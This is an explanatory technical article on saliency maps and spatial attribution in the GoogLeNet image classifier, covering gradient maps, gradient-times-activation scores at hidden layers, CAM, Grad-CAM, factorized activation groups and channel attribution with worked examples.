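# Spatial attribution with saliency maps in GoogLeNet: how each image location gets its score, and what the scores show

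## GoogLeNet, its activations and the first saliency maps

A saliency map is a heatmap that shows which parts of an image a neural network's output depends on. Researchers use these maps to find out why an image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes, gave a particular answer. Early maps gave every pixel a number, while spatial attribution gives one to each cell of a much coarser grid inside the network. Each cell responds to a patch of the photograph, and its number estimates how much the features the network detected there raised or lowered the score of a class such as "Labrador retriever".

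Much of the early work on this method used GoogLeNet, a classifier that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Going deeper with convolutions*. Many later papers call it InceptionV1. GoogLeNet won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest, which supplied about 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. A program failed on an image if its five best guesses didn't include the right class. Seven trained versions of GoogLeNet, with their predictions averaged over 144 crops of each image, failed on 6.67% of the images. One version with one crop failed on 10.07%.

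GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is now used for research rather than for its accuracy. When OpenAI introduced Microscope, a public collection of neuron visualizations, it called GoogLeNet one of the "model organisms" of interpretability research, by analogy with the few species that biologists study in depth. In the same announcement, OpenAI joked about the five versions of InceptionV1 in circulation. Having several versions is a real nuisance because a channel's number identifies it only within one trained version.

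### From a photograph to 1,000 scores

GoogLeNet takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers (red, green and blue) for each pixel. Most of its computation consists of convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of learned weights across its input, multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them at each position, and adds up the products. GoogLeNet then replaces every negative result with zero, a step called ReLU. At a few points, a max-pooling step halves the height and width of these results by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood.

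The opening convolutions and poolings reduce the image to a 28×28 grid. Nine "Inception modules" follow. Each module runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters and a pooling branch in parallel, then stacks the four outputs. Researchers name each module's output by its place in the network, from mixed3a to mixed5b. *Summit* (2019), a paper on visualizing such networks, treats these nine as the network's main layers, as earlier interpretability work did.

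The grid sizes and channel counts below come from Szegedy and colleagues. A channel is one feature detector, which the network runs at every grid position. The last column draws on the tour of the layers in the appendix to *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017).

| Layer | Grid | Channels | What its channels seem to respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | Simple textures |
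| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | More complex textures, still very local |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | First parts of objects, such as dogs' eyes |
| mixed4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | Billiard balls, trees against sky and ground |
| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | Wheels, palm trees, dogs on leashes |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | Dog snouts, snake heads, some unrelated mixtures |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | Turtle shells, cat fur, sombreros |
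| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 | Candles, brass instruments, traffic lights |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | Mostly collages with no clear subject |

After mixed5b the network averages each of the 1,024 channels over the 49 cells of the grid. A final layer turns the 1,024 averages into 1,000 class scores, the logits. For a class k,

logit(k) = b(k) + Σ w(k, c) · m(c),

where the sum runs over the channels c, m(c) is the average of channel c, w(k, c) is a learned weight and b(k) is a constant. So the step from mixed5b to a logit is linear, as *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) points out, and anyone can read off exactly what each channel added. From mixed4d the route to a logit passes through several more rounds of convolution, ReLU and pooling, and no such exact reading exists.

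The final layer, the softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. This yields 1,000 positive numbers that add up to 1 and serve as probabilities. Attribution usually uses the logits instead, because the probability of a class also depends on the logits of the other classes. If there were only two classes, both with a logit of 2, each would have a probability of 0.5. Lowering the second logit to 0 would raise the probability of the first class to 0.88, although the evidence for it had not changed.

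### Locations and channels

Any hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) produces a block of numbers with two spatial axes and one channel axis. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) picture this block as a cube in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. At mixed4d it measures 14 by 14 by 528, or 103,488 numbers per photograph. Each number is an activation, the output of one unit (often called a "neuron"). The ReLU keeps activations from falling below zero, and a zero means the unit detected nothing at that location.

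One channel of the block contains 196 activations, one for each grid cell, which record where in the photograph a single detector responded and how strongly. Spatial attribution instead scores locations. Each location is one cell (x, y) of the grid and has 528 activations, one for each channel, which record everything the layer detected around that point.

Neighbouring locations are 16 pixels apart in the input image at mixed4d and 32 pixels apart at mixed5b. Each mixed4d location receives input from a patch wider than 16 pixels, so neighbouring patches overlap. A heatmap cell drawn as a 16-pixel square therefore covers only part of the image area that could have influenced it.

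### Putting a picture to a channel

People can't tell what a channel responds to from its number, so they usually use feature visualization, which makes an image that activates a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert start from random noise, compute how changing each pixel would affect the target's activation, shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeat. The target can be a unit at one location, a whole channel or a class logit. Without further constraints, this produces unrecognisable high-frequency static that strongly activates the network. The three researchers therefore penalise such noise, and they randomly jitter, rotate or rescale the image before each step so that only patterns that survive small changes remain. The result for one channel might look like a field of drooping ears. *An Overview of Early Vision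 in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) compares such a picture to a variable name in a computer program, because it is easier to remember than a number but doesn't fully explain what the unit does.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues chose GoogLeNet because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful". They said they did not know why. GoogLeNet is an odd choice in some respects, because it predates batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser, which made deep networks much easier to train. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues also describe its first-layer filters as messy compared with those of other models.

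*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested something close to this impression. The study drew about 84 units at random from each of nine image networks, of which GoogLeNet was the oldest. Crowd workers studied example images for a unit, then tried to pick which of two new photographs activated it more strongly. When the examples were natural photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks (guessing would give 50%), and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. When the examples were feature visualizations, people did worse on every network, but GoogLeNet was in the top two. Its high ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers had developed and tuned feature visualization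 mostly on GoogLeNet. These results probably mean that GoogLeNet's units are about as meaningful as those of other networks, and that the tools for looking at units fit GoogLeNet best.

Another advantage of GoogLeNet is that much is already known about it. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, a 2025 paper, returned to the same layers with a newer method that describes a layer's activations in terms of learned features. At mixed4d, it found colour features largely in the 1×1 branch, while features for animal parts relied more on the 5×5 branch.

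### The gradient map of 2013

Saliency maps for deep classifiers predate GoogLeNet. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman proposed theirs in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), Davies and Khakzar credit early work of this kind with coining the term, and say that for several years afterwards "interpretation" in deep learning mostly meant such methods.

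The saliency map is computed from gradients. The gradient of a class's logit with respect to one pixel's red value is the change in the logit divided by the tiny change in the red value that caused it. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 red, green and blue values. Backpropagation, the procedure also used to train the network, computes the gradients for all of them in a single backward pass, so there is no need to test each value separately.

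Simonyan and colleagues justify the use of the gradient by starting from a linear classifier. If the score is S(I) = wᵀI + b, where I is the image written as one long list of numbers, then the size of each weight in w shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear. Close to a given image I₀, though, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradients at I₀. They compute the map value of the pixel in row i and column j as

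M(i, j) = max over r of |∂S/∂I(i, j, r)|,

where r runs over the three colour channels. A pixel with gradients of 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 for red, green and blue gets the value 0.05. The minus sign disappears, and with it the information that more green would have lowered the score.

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the maps reflected the objects in the images by entering them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, which required a box around the object. Their network was an earlier design with five convolutional layers. They treated the top 5% of pixels by saliency as samples of the object and the bottom 30% as samples of the background, used a colour-segmentation program to classify the rest, and drew the box around the largest connected object region. Their error was 46.4%. The winner's error was 29.9%, but its method had learned from more than class labels, while theirs had learned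 only from class labels. Their own entry from the year before, which was trained on marked locations, had an error of 50.0%. So the gradients carry information about where an object is, though the segmentation step also contributed to the result. Simonyan and colleagues added that step because the raw map may cover only the most distinctive part of the object.

### Sensitivity and attribution

A large gradient shows that the score would react to a change in a pixel. It does not show that the pixel contributed much to the score the network actually produced. An example from Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, makes the difference concrete. An investor's capital after ten years is

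C = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10. By sensitivity the second investment matters far more, because an extra euro placed there returns nearly ten times as much. Now suppose that the investor put 100,000 euros into the first and 1,000 into the second. The first produced 105,000 of the final capital and the second only 10,000. By attribution the order flips.

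Each attribution was the gradient multiplied by the amount invested. It measures a contribution relative to a baseline, which here is investing nothing. Because this example is linear, the product is exact, and removing the first investment lowers the capital by 105,000. In a deep network the same product, which Ancona and colleagues call "gradient × input", is only an estimate, because the gradient can change between the baseline and the actual value.

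The 2013 map shows sensitivity. For a photograph that a classifier labels "rooster", *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) explains that this kind of heatmap marks the pixels one would have to change to make the picture more or less rooster-like to the classifier. This is different from showing what made the classifier answer "rooster". Because the 2013 method takes the absolute value, it also cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Ancona and colleagues left it out of their comparison for that reason.

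### From pixels to hidden layers

Multiplying the pixel map by the input would turn it into an attribution map, but Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues raised two objections that no pixel-level formula would resolve.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" questions whether single pixels are a sensible unit of explanation. A pixel means very little apart from its neighbours. Brightening a photograph slightly changes every pixel value but not what the photograph shows. A single colour value is also far removed from a concept like "Labrador retriever", so even with a perfectly accurate score for a pixel, a reader wouldn't know what about that pixel mattered.

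Their other complaint was that a traditional saliency map shows one class at a time and gives the reader no way to look further into a particular point. This is a limit of the display more than of the mathematics. Backpropagation can produce a map for any of the 1,000 classes, but 1,000 separate heatmaps are too many to be useful.

So they applied attribution to the hidden layers instead. There, one can ask whether the floppy ear that the network detected at a certain location mattered for "Labrador retriever", rather than whether a pixel's colour did, and estimate the answer from the activations at that location and their gradients. Feature visualizations help people describe those activations by showing what the neurons detect. In a Google blog post about the article, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) contrast a report that "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which is little use even to experts,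 with a report that the floppy ear detector fired. The display is also more manageable because mixed4d has 196 locations, while the image has 50,176 pixels, and a reader can select one location and see which classes it supports.

A baseline of zero also makes more sense in a hidden layer than at the input. A zero activation there means that the detector did not respond. GoogLeNet subtracts the average colour from its input, so a pixel value of zero is an average shade, and it is hard to justify measuring contributions from that.

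Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues add that, in their experience, attribution from high-level features to the output had been much more consistent than attribution to the input, but they give no figures. Using high-level features assumes that the detectors respond to roughly what their pictures suggest, and the same researchers had found neurons that respond to mixtures such as cats and cars. It also reduces resolution. Mixed4d has one location for every 256 pixels, which is too coarse to trace the outline of an ear.

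## The dog-and-cat photograph: computing a score for each location

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues try spatial attribution on a photograph with a dog on the left and a cat on the right. GoogLeNet has a suitable class for each animal, "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". If the method works, high scores should appear on the left in the map for "Labrador retriever" and on the right in the map for "tiger cat".

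### From activations to a heatmap

At mixed4d, the calculation for one class goes as follows:

1. Run the photograph through GoogLeNet and store the activations of mixed4d, a block h of 14 × 14 × 528 numbers.
2. Choose a class k, such as "Labrador retriever", and take its logit.
3. Backpropagate from that logit down to mixed4d and stop there. This gives a gradient for every activation in the block.
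4. Multiply every activation by its own gradient.
5. At each location, add up the 528 products.

In one line,

A(x, y, k) = Σ_c h(x, y, c) · ∂logit_k/∂h(x, y, c),

where c runs over the channels. This is the "gradient × input" product from the investment example, with hidden activations in place of the sums invested. A single backward pass is enough for all 196 scores of a class, and colouring each grid cell by its score gives the saliency map.

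Suppose a layer had only three channels, with activations of 3, 1 and 0 at one location, and the gradients of the "Labrador retriever" logit there were 0.5, −0.2 and 4. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives 1.5, −0.2 and 0, so the location scores 1.3. The third channel has the largest gradient, so even a small activation in it would raise the logit sharply. But its activation is 0, so it adds nothing to the score. A map of sensitivity would highlight this location mainly because of the third channel, even though the feature that channel detects is absent there.

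Scores are in the same units as logits. If the Labrador logit rose by 1.3 and all the others stayed the same, the softmax would multiply the probability of "Labrador retriever" relative to every other class by e^1.3, or about 3.7. A score of zero is harder to interpret because it could come from a blank patch of wall or from products of 5 and −5 that cancel. Only splitting the score by channel would distinguish the two.

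### What the score estimates

The formula comes from treating the upper part of the network as if it were linear. Close to the stored activations h, the logit for slightly different activations h′ is approximately

logit_k(h′) ≈ logit_k(h) + Σ (h′ − h) · ∂logit_k/∂h,

where the sum runs over every activation in the layer. Now let h′ be the same as h except at one location (x, y), where every channel is zero. The difference h′ − h is then −h at that location and zero everywhere else, so the right-hand side becomes logit_k(h) − A(x, y, k). The score therefore estimates how far the logit would fall if all the detectors at that location had been silent. Anyone can check the estimate by actually setting those activations to zero and running the rest of the network again, a procedure called ablation.

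At mixed5b the estimate is exact, because the step from there to a logit is linear. With the channel averages written out, the earlier formula for the logit reads

logit_k = b(k) + (1/49) Σ_{x,y} Σ_c w(k, c) · h(x, y, c).

The gradient of this expression with respect to h(x, y, c) is w(k, c)/49. It is a constant, the same for every photograph and every location. Putting it into the attribution formula gives

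A(x, y, k) = (1/49) Σ_c w(k, c) · h(x, y, c),

and adding up all 49 locations gives logit_k − b(k). So the scores account for the whole logit apart from the bias b(k), which is the logit the class would have if mixed5b were entirely blank. Silencing any one location lowers the logit by exactly that location's score, regardless of the rest of the picture.

Earlier in the network, at mixed4d, the score is only an approximation. The many ReLUs and max-pooling operations between mixed4d and the logits pass some numbers on and block others. As long as a change doesn't affect which numbers get through, the upper layers are linear and the gradient describes them exactly. But silencing a whole location is a large change, which usually does affect which numbers get through.

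With the true gradient, the 196 scores at mixed4d still add up to the logit minus a remainder, as in the exact result. But the remainder now depends on how the photograph sets the switches, so it is no longer fixed for each class.

### Two repairs for noisy gradients

The formula gives speckled maps when applied to the unmodified GoogLeNet. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues trace the speckle to GoogLeNet's strided max pooling, in which the pooling window moves more than one cell at a time. One such step, between mixed4d and the logits, slides a 3×3 window over the 14×14 grid of mixed4e two cells at a time, which reduces the grid to 7×7.

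The noise arises during backpropagation, which sends a window's whole gradient to the unit that had the largest activation and nothing to the others. If two neighbouring units on the dog's snout had activations of 3.0 and 2.9, the first would get the whole gradient, although a trivial change to the photograph could have reversed their order. Neighbouring cells can therefore get very different scores even though they contain nearly the same thing.

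The checkerboard instead comes from overlap between windows. Each window is three cells wide and the step between windows is two cells, so the cells along each row alternate between belonging to two windows and one. On the full grid, a cell away from the border belongs to one, two or four windows. A cell in four windows has four chances to receive gradient, which produces a regular pattern unrelated to the dog or the cat.

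To deal with the noise, the team shared each window's gradient among its units in proportion to their activations. If two units in a window have activations of 3 and 1, the rest have activations of 0, and the gradient from the layer above is 0.8, ordinary max pooling gives the two units 0.8 and 0, while proportional sharing gives them 0.6 and 0.2. The forward pass is unchanged, so the activations and logits stay the same.

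A post on the PyTorch forum, *How can I more efficiently reduce noise in the gradient*, contains a version of this repair adapted from older TensorFlow code. On the backward pass, it replaces the maximum with the average of the squared activations divided by the average of their absolute values, with 0.01 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This is a weighted average in which larger activations count for more. Its derivative doesn't share the gradient quite proportionally, although the post describes it that way. Ignoring the 0.01, the two units above would get 0.7 and −0.1. The weaker unit's gradient is negative because raising its activation gives more weight to a low value, which pulls the average down.

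In either version, the scores no longer add up as they do with the true gradient. For these two units, activation times gradient comes to 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 with ordinary max pooling, but 2.0 with the shared gradient. A map made from altered gradients also may no longer reflect the model.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues say they cancelled out the checkerboard but don't explain how. One simple way would be to divide each cell's gradient by the number of windows that contain the cell.

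Later work on other networks supports their diagnosis. In *Saliency strikes back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that the gradients of ResNet50, a newer and deeper image classifier, had a clear checkerboard pattern after max pooling and a weaker one after average pooling. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so the pattern must come from the architecture rather than from training. VGG16, an older classifier, behaved much the same way.

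Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether the fine-grained part of the gradient carries useful information. They filtered it out of the pixel gradient and measured how well the rest predicted the network's output when they changed the image slightly. The filtered gradient did almost as well as the full one, and much better than a shuffled gradient or one of all zeros, so most of what they removed was probably noise. This is good evidence for smoothing in general, but weaker evidence for proportional sharing at mixed4d, because the experiment filtered pixel gradients with a different kind of filter and did not include GoogLeNet.

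### CAM and Grad-CAM

The exact formula at mixed5b is older than spatial attribution. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, proposed the class activation map, or CAM:

CAM(x, y, k) = Σ_c w(k, c) · h(x, y, c).

Each value in Zhou and colleagues' map is 49 times the attribution score at mixed5b, so the two heatmaps look identical once scaled to the same range. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero, which they say had little or no effect on accuracy, so their map adds up to the entire class score. The maps change with the class, as they should. In one of their examples, a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marks the round upper part and the map for "palace" marks the flat lower part.

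CAM works only on the last layer before the averaging, which in GoogLeNet has a 7×7 grid. To get a finer map, Zhou and colleagues removed everything after mixed4e, added a new convolution with 1,024 channels followed by averaging and a softmax layer, and trained the network further on ImageNet. This gave them a 14×14 map. They then drew a box around the largest connected region above 20% of the map's maximum. Allowing five guesses per image, their localisation error was 43.0%, against 49.3% for the original GoogLeNet and 50.6% for the 2013 gradient map on GoogLeNet. The finer grid helped to locate the object, but the shortened network classified slightly worse (13.2% error instead of 11.3%), and its maps explain its own answers, not GoogLeNet's.

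Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to alter the network. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all N locations of a layer to get one weight for each channel,

g(k, c) = (1/N) Σ_{x,y} ∂logit_k/∂h(x, y, c),

and then computes

GradCAM(x, y, k) = max(0, Σ_c g(k, c) · h(x, y, c)).

At mixed5b, Grad-CAM's averaging makes no difference because the gradient is already the same at every location. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that for networks of this kind, Grad-CAM's channel weights equal CAM's up to a constant factor. At mixed4d, the gradient varies by location, so Grad-CAM and spatial attribution give different scores. A simplified example has two locations and one channel, a floppy-ear detector with an activation of 2 at both. The gradient for "Labrador retriever" is 0.5 next to the dog's snout and −0.3 next to the cat's whiskers. Spatial attribution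 gives the locations scores of 1.0 and −0.6. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.1 and gives both locations 0.2, so the detector's activation near the cat gets as much credit for "Labrador retriever" as its activation near the dog.

| Method | Multiplies h(x, y, c) by | Negative totals | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | The final-layer weight w(k, c) | Kept | Last layer before averaging |
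| Grad-CAM | The gradient averaged over all locations | Set to zero | Any layer, usually the last convolutional one |
| Spatial attribution | The gradient at (x, y) itself | Kept | Any layer |

Averaging has the advantage of smoothing out much of the noise from max pooling. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes its attribution method as similar to Grad-CAM, but with the shared pooling gradient in place of the spatial average. Unlike Grad-CAM, spatial attribution alters the gradient but keeps local context. For a photograph of two animals, keeping local context is more important than keeping the true gradient.

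The averaging may also partly explain why Selvaraju and colleagues got progressively worse maps at shallower layers of VGG-16. They attribute this to the shallower layers' smaller receptive fields (the patches of the image that can influence a unit) and purely local features. An edge detector's gradient probably also varies a lot from place to place, which would make its average a poor estimate of the gradient at any one place.

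Grad-CAM's other change is to set negative totals to zero. Without this step, the localisation error on VGG-16 rose from 59.7% to 75.0% when the researchers allowed one guess per image. They explain that negative values tend to fall on other objects. That is a good reason to discard them when drawing a box around the dog, but they are worth keeping when explaining an answer, because they show that the cat counted against "Labrador retriever".

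Selvaraju and colleagues also used a dog-and-cat picture, showing a boxer and a tiger cat. They altered it imperceptibly so that VGG-16 assigned "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the right animals. The researchers present this as a sign of robustness, which is reasonable if the goal is to locate the dog. But it also means that a bright patch on a map for "boxer" is no evidence that the network gave "boxer" a high probability. The map shows where the support for a class lies, and a reader has to check the logit to learn whether that support was enough.

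They also compared the maps with the effect of masking patches of the image, using 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the patches. Neither method agreed closely with the masking results. Some of the disagreement may come from the masking itself, since a blank square is an unusual input for a classifier.

### Six groups of activations

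Even 196 scores are a lot to read, and neighbouring locations often contain much the same features. The code that accompanies *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore also scores groups of activations. It writes the mixed4d block as a table with 196 rows, one for each location, and 528 columns, one for each channel. Matrix factorization then approximates this table by the product of two much smaller ones. With six groups,

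h(x, y, c) ≈ Σ_i s_i(x, y) · v_i(c), for i from 1 to 6.

Here s_i maps how strongly group i is present at each location, and v_i lists how much each channel belongs to the group. If several ear, fur and snout channels respond together across the dog's face, one group can represent them all. The code uses non-negative matrix factorization, which allows no negative numbers in the maps or the lists. This suits activations after a ReLU, which are never negative. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues also had the impression that the constraint made the groups more independent and more meaningful, but they did not measure this.

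The same attribution formula gives a group's score. The group's share of the activations, s_i(x, y) · v_i(c), replaces h, and the sum runs over all locations as well as all channels. For the dog-and-cat photograph, the code prints the scores below. It orders the groups from left to right by the location where each is strongest. The last column is the difference between the two scores and is not part of the code's output.

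| Group, left to right | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.1 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.0 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.7 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.9 |

These scores are for groups, which can spread over much of the photograph, so a score of 3.75 doesn't mean that any single cell of the grid has that score. The run also used the plain gradient, without either of the two repairs. That probably matters less here than in a heatmap, because each score is the sum of thousands of products and some of the noise should cancel.

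The estimated effects match the animals' positions in the photograph. The two groups furthest to the left, where the dog is, strongly raise "Labrador retriever" and slightly lower "tiger cat". The two furthest to the right, on the cat's side, raise "tiger cat" and lower "Labrador retriever". Group 6 lowers the Labrador logit by considerably more than it raises the cat's. Grad-CAM's final step would hide such negative effects.

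Group 3 shows why both columns are needed. It lowers the Labrador logit by 1.20, so a map for that class alone would mark it as evidence against the dog. But it lowers the tiger cat logit by even more, so it slightly raises the dog's score relative to the cat's. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so the last column is the relevant one for explaining why the label is Labrador and not tiger cat. Group 4 raises both logits by similar amounts, so it hardly affects this comparison.

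The tiger cat scores add up to about −0.2. The tiger cat logit may differ from this sum because the biases in the later layers also contribute to the logit, and six groups reproduce the activations only roughly. The negative sum therefore doesn't mean that the network found no cat.

The groups depend on the choice of six as their number, and a different number would divide the same activations differently. The factorization fits only this photograph, so its group 2 has no counterpart in the next one. Because the code factorizes activations, the groups summarize what the network detected, whether or not it affected the answer. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues point out that factorizing the attributions instead could produce groups that better describe what caused the answer.

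### A thousand classes, and other layers

Every location has a score for each of the 1,000 classes. Backpropagation would need 1,000 passes to compute them all, one for each class. A quicker method is to push one location's activations forward through the linear approximation of the upper layers. Each pass gives that location's scores for all 1,000 classes, so mixed4d, with its 196 locations, needs 196 passes.

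Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues display each location's 1,000 scores as a colour, using dimensionality reduction, a family of techniques that compress long lists into a few numbers while keeping similar lists close together. Locations that support similar classes get similar colours. The dog and cat in the photograph should therefore stand out from each other without anyone having to name a class beforehand, as an ordinary saliency map requires.

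The colours have no fixed meaning. A few numbers cannot preserve everything in a list of 1,000, so two locations of the same colour may still support different classes. To compensate, the display lists the main classes when a reader points at a location. It also draws locations with stronger activations larger, which helps readers tell places where the network detected little from places where it detected a lot that had no bearing on the class.

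The same method works between two hidden layers, because the formula needs only a single number as its target, which can be a logit or, for instance, the overall strength of the activations at one location of mixed5a. The scores at mixed4d then estimate how much each location contributed to what the network detected at that point of mixed5a. In the interactive version, pointing at a location in one layer masks the other layers according to their attribution. A reader can start from "Labrador retriever", find a location on the dog's head at mixed5a, and then see which locations at mixed4d contributed to it.

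Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues consider attribution between adjacent layers to be "on firm grounding" because the mapping between them is essentially linear. This is slightly overstated if a layer means a whole Inception module, since the 3×3 and 5×5 filters inside a module each follow a smaller convolution with its own ReLU, and another branch contains max pooling. But far fewer nonlinear operations separate mixed4d from mixed4e than from a logit, so the estimate is probably more accurate over one module than over the rest of the network. Errors should build up when a reader chains such estimates through many layers.

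### How much of the photograph a location covers

A heatmap is usually laid over the photograph, which makes it look more precise than it is. At mixed4d, 196 values determine the colours of 50,176 pixels. Zhou and colleagues enlarge their maps to the size of the image, and Selvaraju and colleagues interpolate between grid points when they combine a map with a pixel-level one. This produces a smooth blob whose edge may seem to follow the dog's head, but the network computes values only at the grid points, and the curve between them comes from the enlargement.

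Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to help train a system that outlines objects. The system missed the bicycles in one picture, and they suggest that a 14×14 map is too coarse for such thin objects. Showing the cells as squares, without smoothing, at least lets the reader see how few numbers the map contains.

Smaller cells would not fully solve this, because a cell is also much smaller than its location's receptive field. The width of a receptive field in GoogLeNet follows from the filter sizes. Each filter widens the field by its own width minus one, multiplied by the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells in its input. The opening layers produce a receptive field of 27 pixels. The widest filters in mixed3a and mixed3b are 5×5 and their cells are 8 pixels apart, so each module adds 4 × 8 = 32 pixels, bringing the total to 91. The pooling step after mixed3b adds 16. From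 mixed4a to mixed4e the cells are 16 pixels apart, and each module adds 64. The last pooling step adds 32, and mixed5a and mixed5b, where the cells are 32 pixels apart, add 128 each.

| Layer | Distance between locations, in pixels | Width of receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 8 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 8 | 91 |
| mixed4a | 16 | 171 |
| mixed4d | 16 | 363 |
| mixed5b | 32 | 715 |

Because the photograph is only 224 pixels wide, a location near the middle of mixed4d can receive input from every pixel. The width of a receptive field is an upper limit on the area that influences a location. Many more routes through the network lead to the location from pixels near the centre of its receptive field than from those at the edge. The central pixels therefore usually have more influence, which is why the heatmaps line up with the animals.

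Each grid location corresponds only loosely to the part of the photograph beneath it. A location over the cat's ear may contain features that depend partly on the dog beside it, and its score would include their contribution. The score also doesn't show which pixels produced those features. A high score on the dog's snout means that, by the linear estimate, the activations at that grid location raised the logit. Testing whether the snout's own pixels were responsible would require changing them in the photograph and running the network again.

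## Pointy ears, dots, hog and dalmatian: from a location to its detectors

At mixed4d, each location's score is a sum over 528 channels. A high "hog" score over the side of an animal's head therefore doesn't show that its ears supported "hog", because a channel that detects pointy ears may have supplied most of the sum, hardly any of it, or a negative amount. The same is true of a high "dalmatian" score over a spotted coat. Showing that ears or dots supported a class requires splitting the score by channel, adding up each channel's effect over the photograph, and finding out what the channel responds to.

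GoogLeNet has classes for "hog" and "dalmatian", but the ear and dot examples below, including their numbers, are invented. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses the example of a floppy ear that supports "Labrador retriever".

### Splitting the score of one location

Before the sum over channels, the attribution formula has one product for each channel at each location:

a(x, y, c, k) = h(x, y, c) · ∂logit_k/∂h(x, y, c).

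Suppose that only two channels respond at a location on the animal's head.

| Channel | Activation | Gradient for "hog" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointy ear | 2.0 | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| Fur | 6.0 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Location's score | | | 0 |

The heatmap gives this location the same colour as a patch of blank wall. Yet by the linear estimate, setting the ear channel to zero here would lower the "hog" logit by 1.2, and setting the fur channel to zero would raise it by 1.2. Separate maps for the positive and negative products would show both effects.

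A list of what the network detected at the location would mislead in a different way. Such a list, which Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues call a "semantic dictionary", pairs each activation with a feature visualization of its channel and sorts the pairs by strength. Here the fur picture would come first, because the fur activation is three times as large. A reader who took the list for an explanation would conclude that fur supported "hog", when it counted against it. Activations are also hard to compare between channels, since 6.0 may be ordinary for one channel and exceptional for another. Sorting by product avoids both problems, because the products are all in logit units.

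Semantic dictionaries use pictures because words lose detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear channels, which seem to differ in the ears' length, droopiness and surroundings. When several channels detect the same part, a ranking of single channels can understate how much that part contributes. If three ear channels contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to a class and one snout channel contributes 0.8, the snout channel ranks first, even though the ear channels contribute 1.2 together.

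### Adding up a channel over the photograph

"Pointy ears supported 'hog'" is usually a claim about a whole photograph. Channel attribution therefore adds up each channel's products over all the locations:

B(c, k) = Σ_{x,y} h(x, y, c) · ∂logit_k/∂h(x, y, c).

At mixed4d this gives 528 scores for each class, from the same backward pass that gives the 196 location scores. Both sets have the same total because they group the same 103,488 products differently.

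At mixed5b, the formula reduces to w(k, c) · m(c), the final-layer weight times the channel's average activation. This product doesn't depend on position, so rearranging the mixed5b activations across the grid would leave every logit unchanged.

Suppose a dot channel has an activation of 3.0 at one location and a gradient of 0.8 for "dalmatian". Their product, +2.4, is the same whether the dots are on a dog or a tablecloth, as long as the activation and gradient are the same. The gradient is always the same at mixed5b but can differ at mixed4d, because the later layers might give dots less weight when there is no dog's head nearby. This isn't guaranteed, so a score of +2.4 for a dot channel is not evidence that the network found a spotted dog.

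A reader needs a map of the channel to see where the dots were. In the interface that Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues built, pointing at a channel lays a heatmap of its activations over the photograph. A map of the channel's products would be better for this purpose, because the activation map would show the dots on the cloth as brightly as the dots on the dog even if the gradient at the cloth were near zero.

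Positive and negative contributions can also cancel in a channel's total. An ear channel that adds 1.2 to "hog" near one animal and subtracts 1.2 near another has a total of zero. Even together, the location totals and channel totals don't determine which channel mattered where. In a photograph of two dogs, the ear channel might contribute 2 at the left dog and the dot channel 2 at the right dog. If the two channels switched locations, every total would stay the same.

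Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of total are "extremely lossy". But reading every product is impractical, and they estimate that going through even the long tail of channels with slight effects would take hours. So the display shows only the channels with the largest scores.

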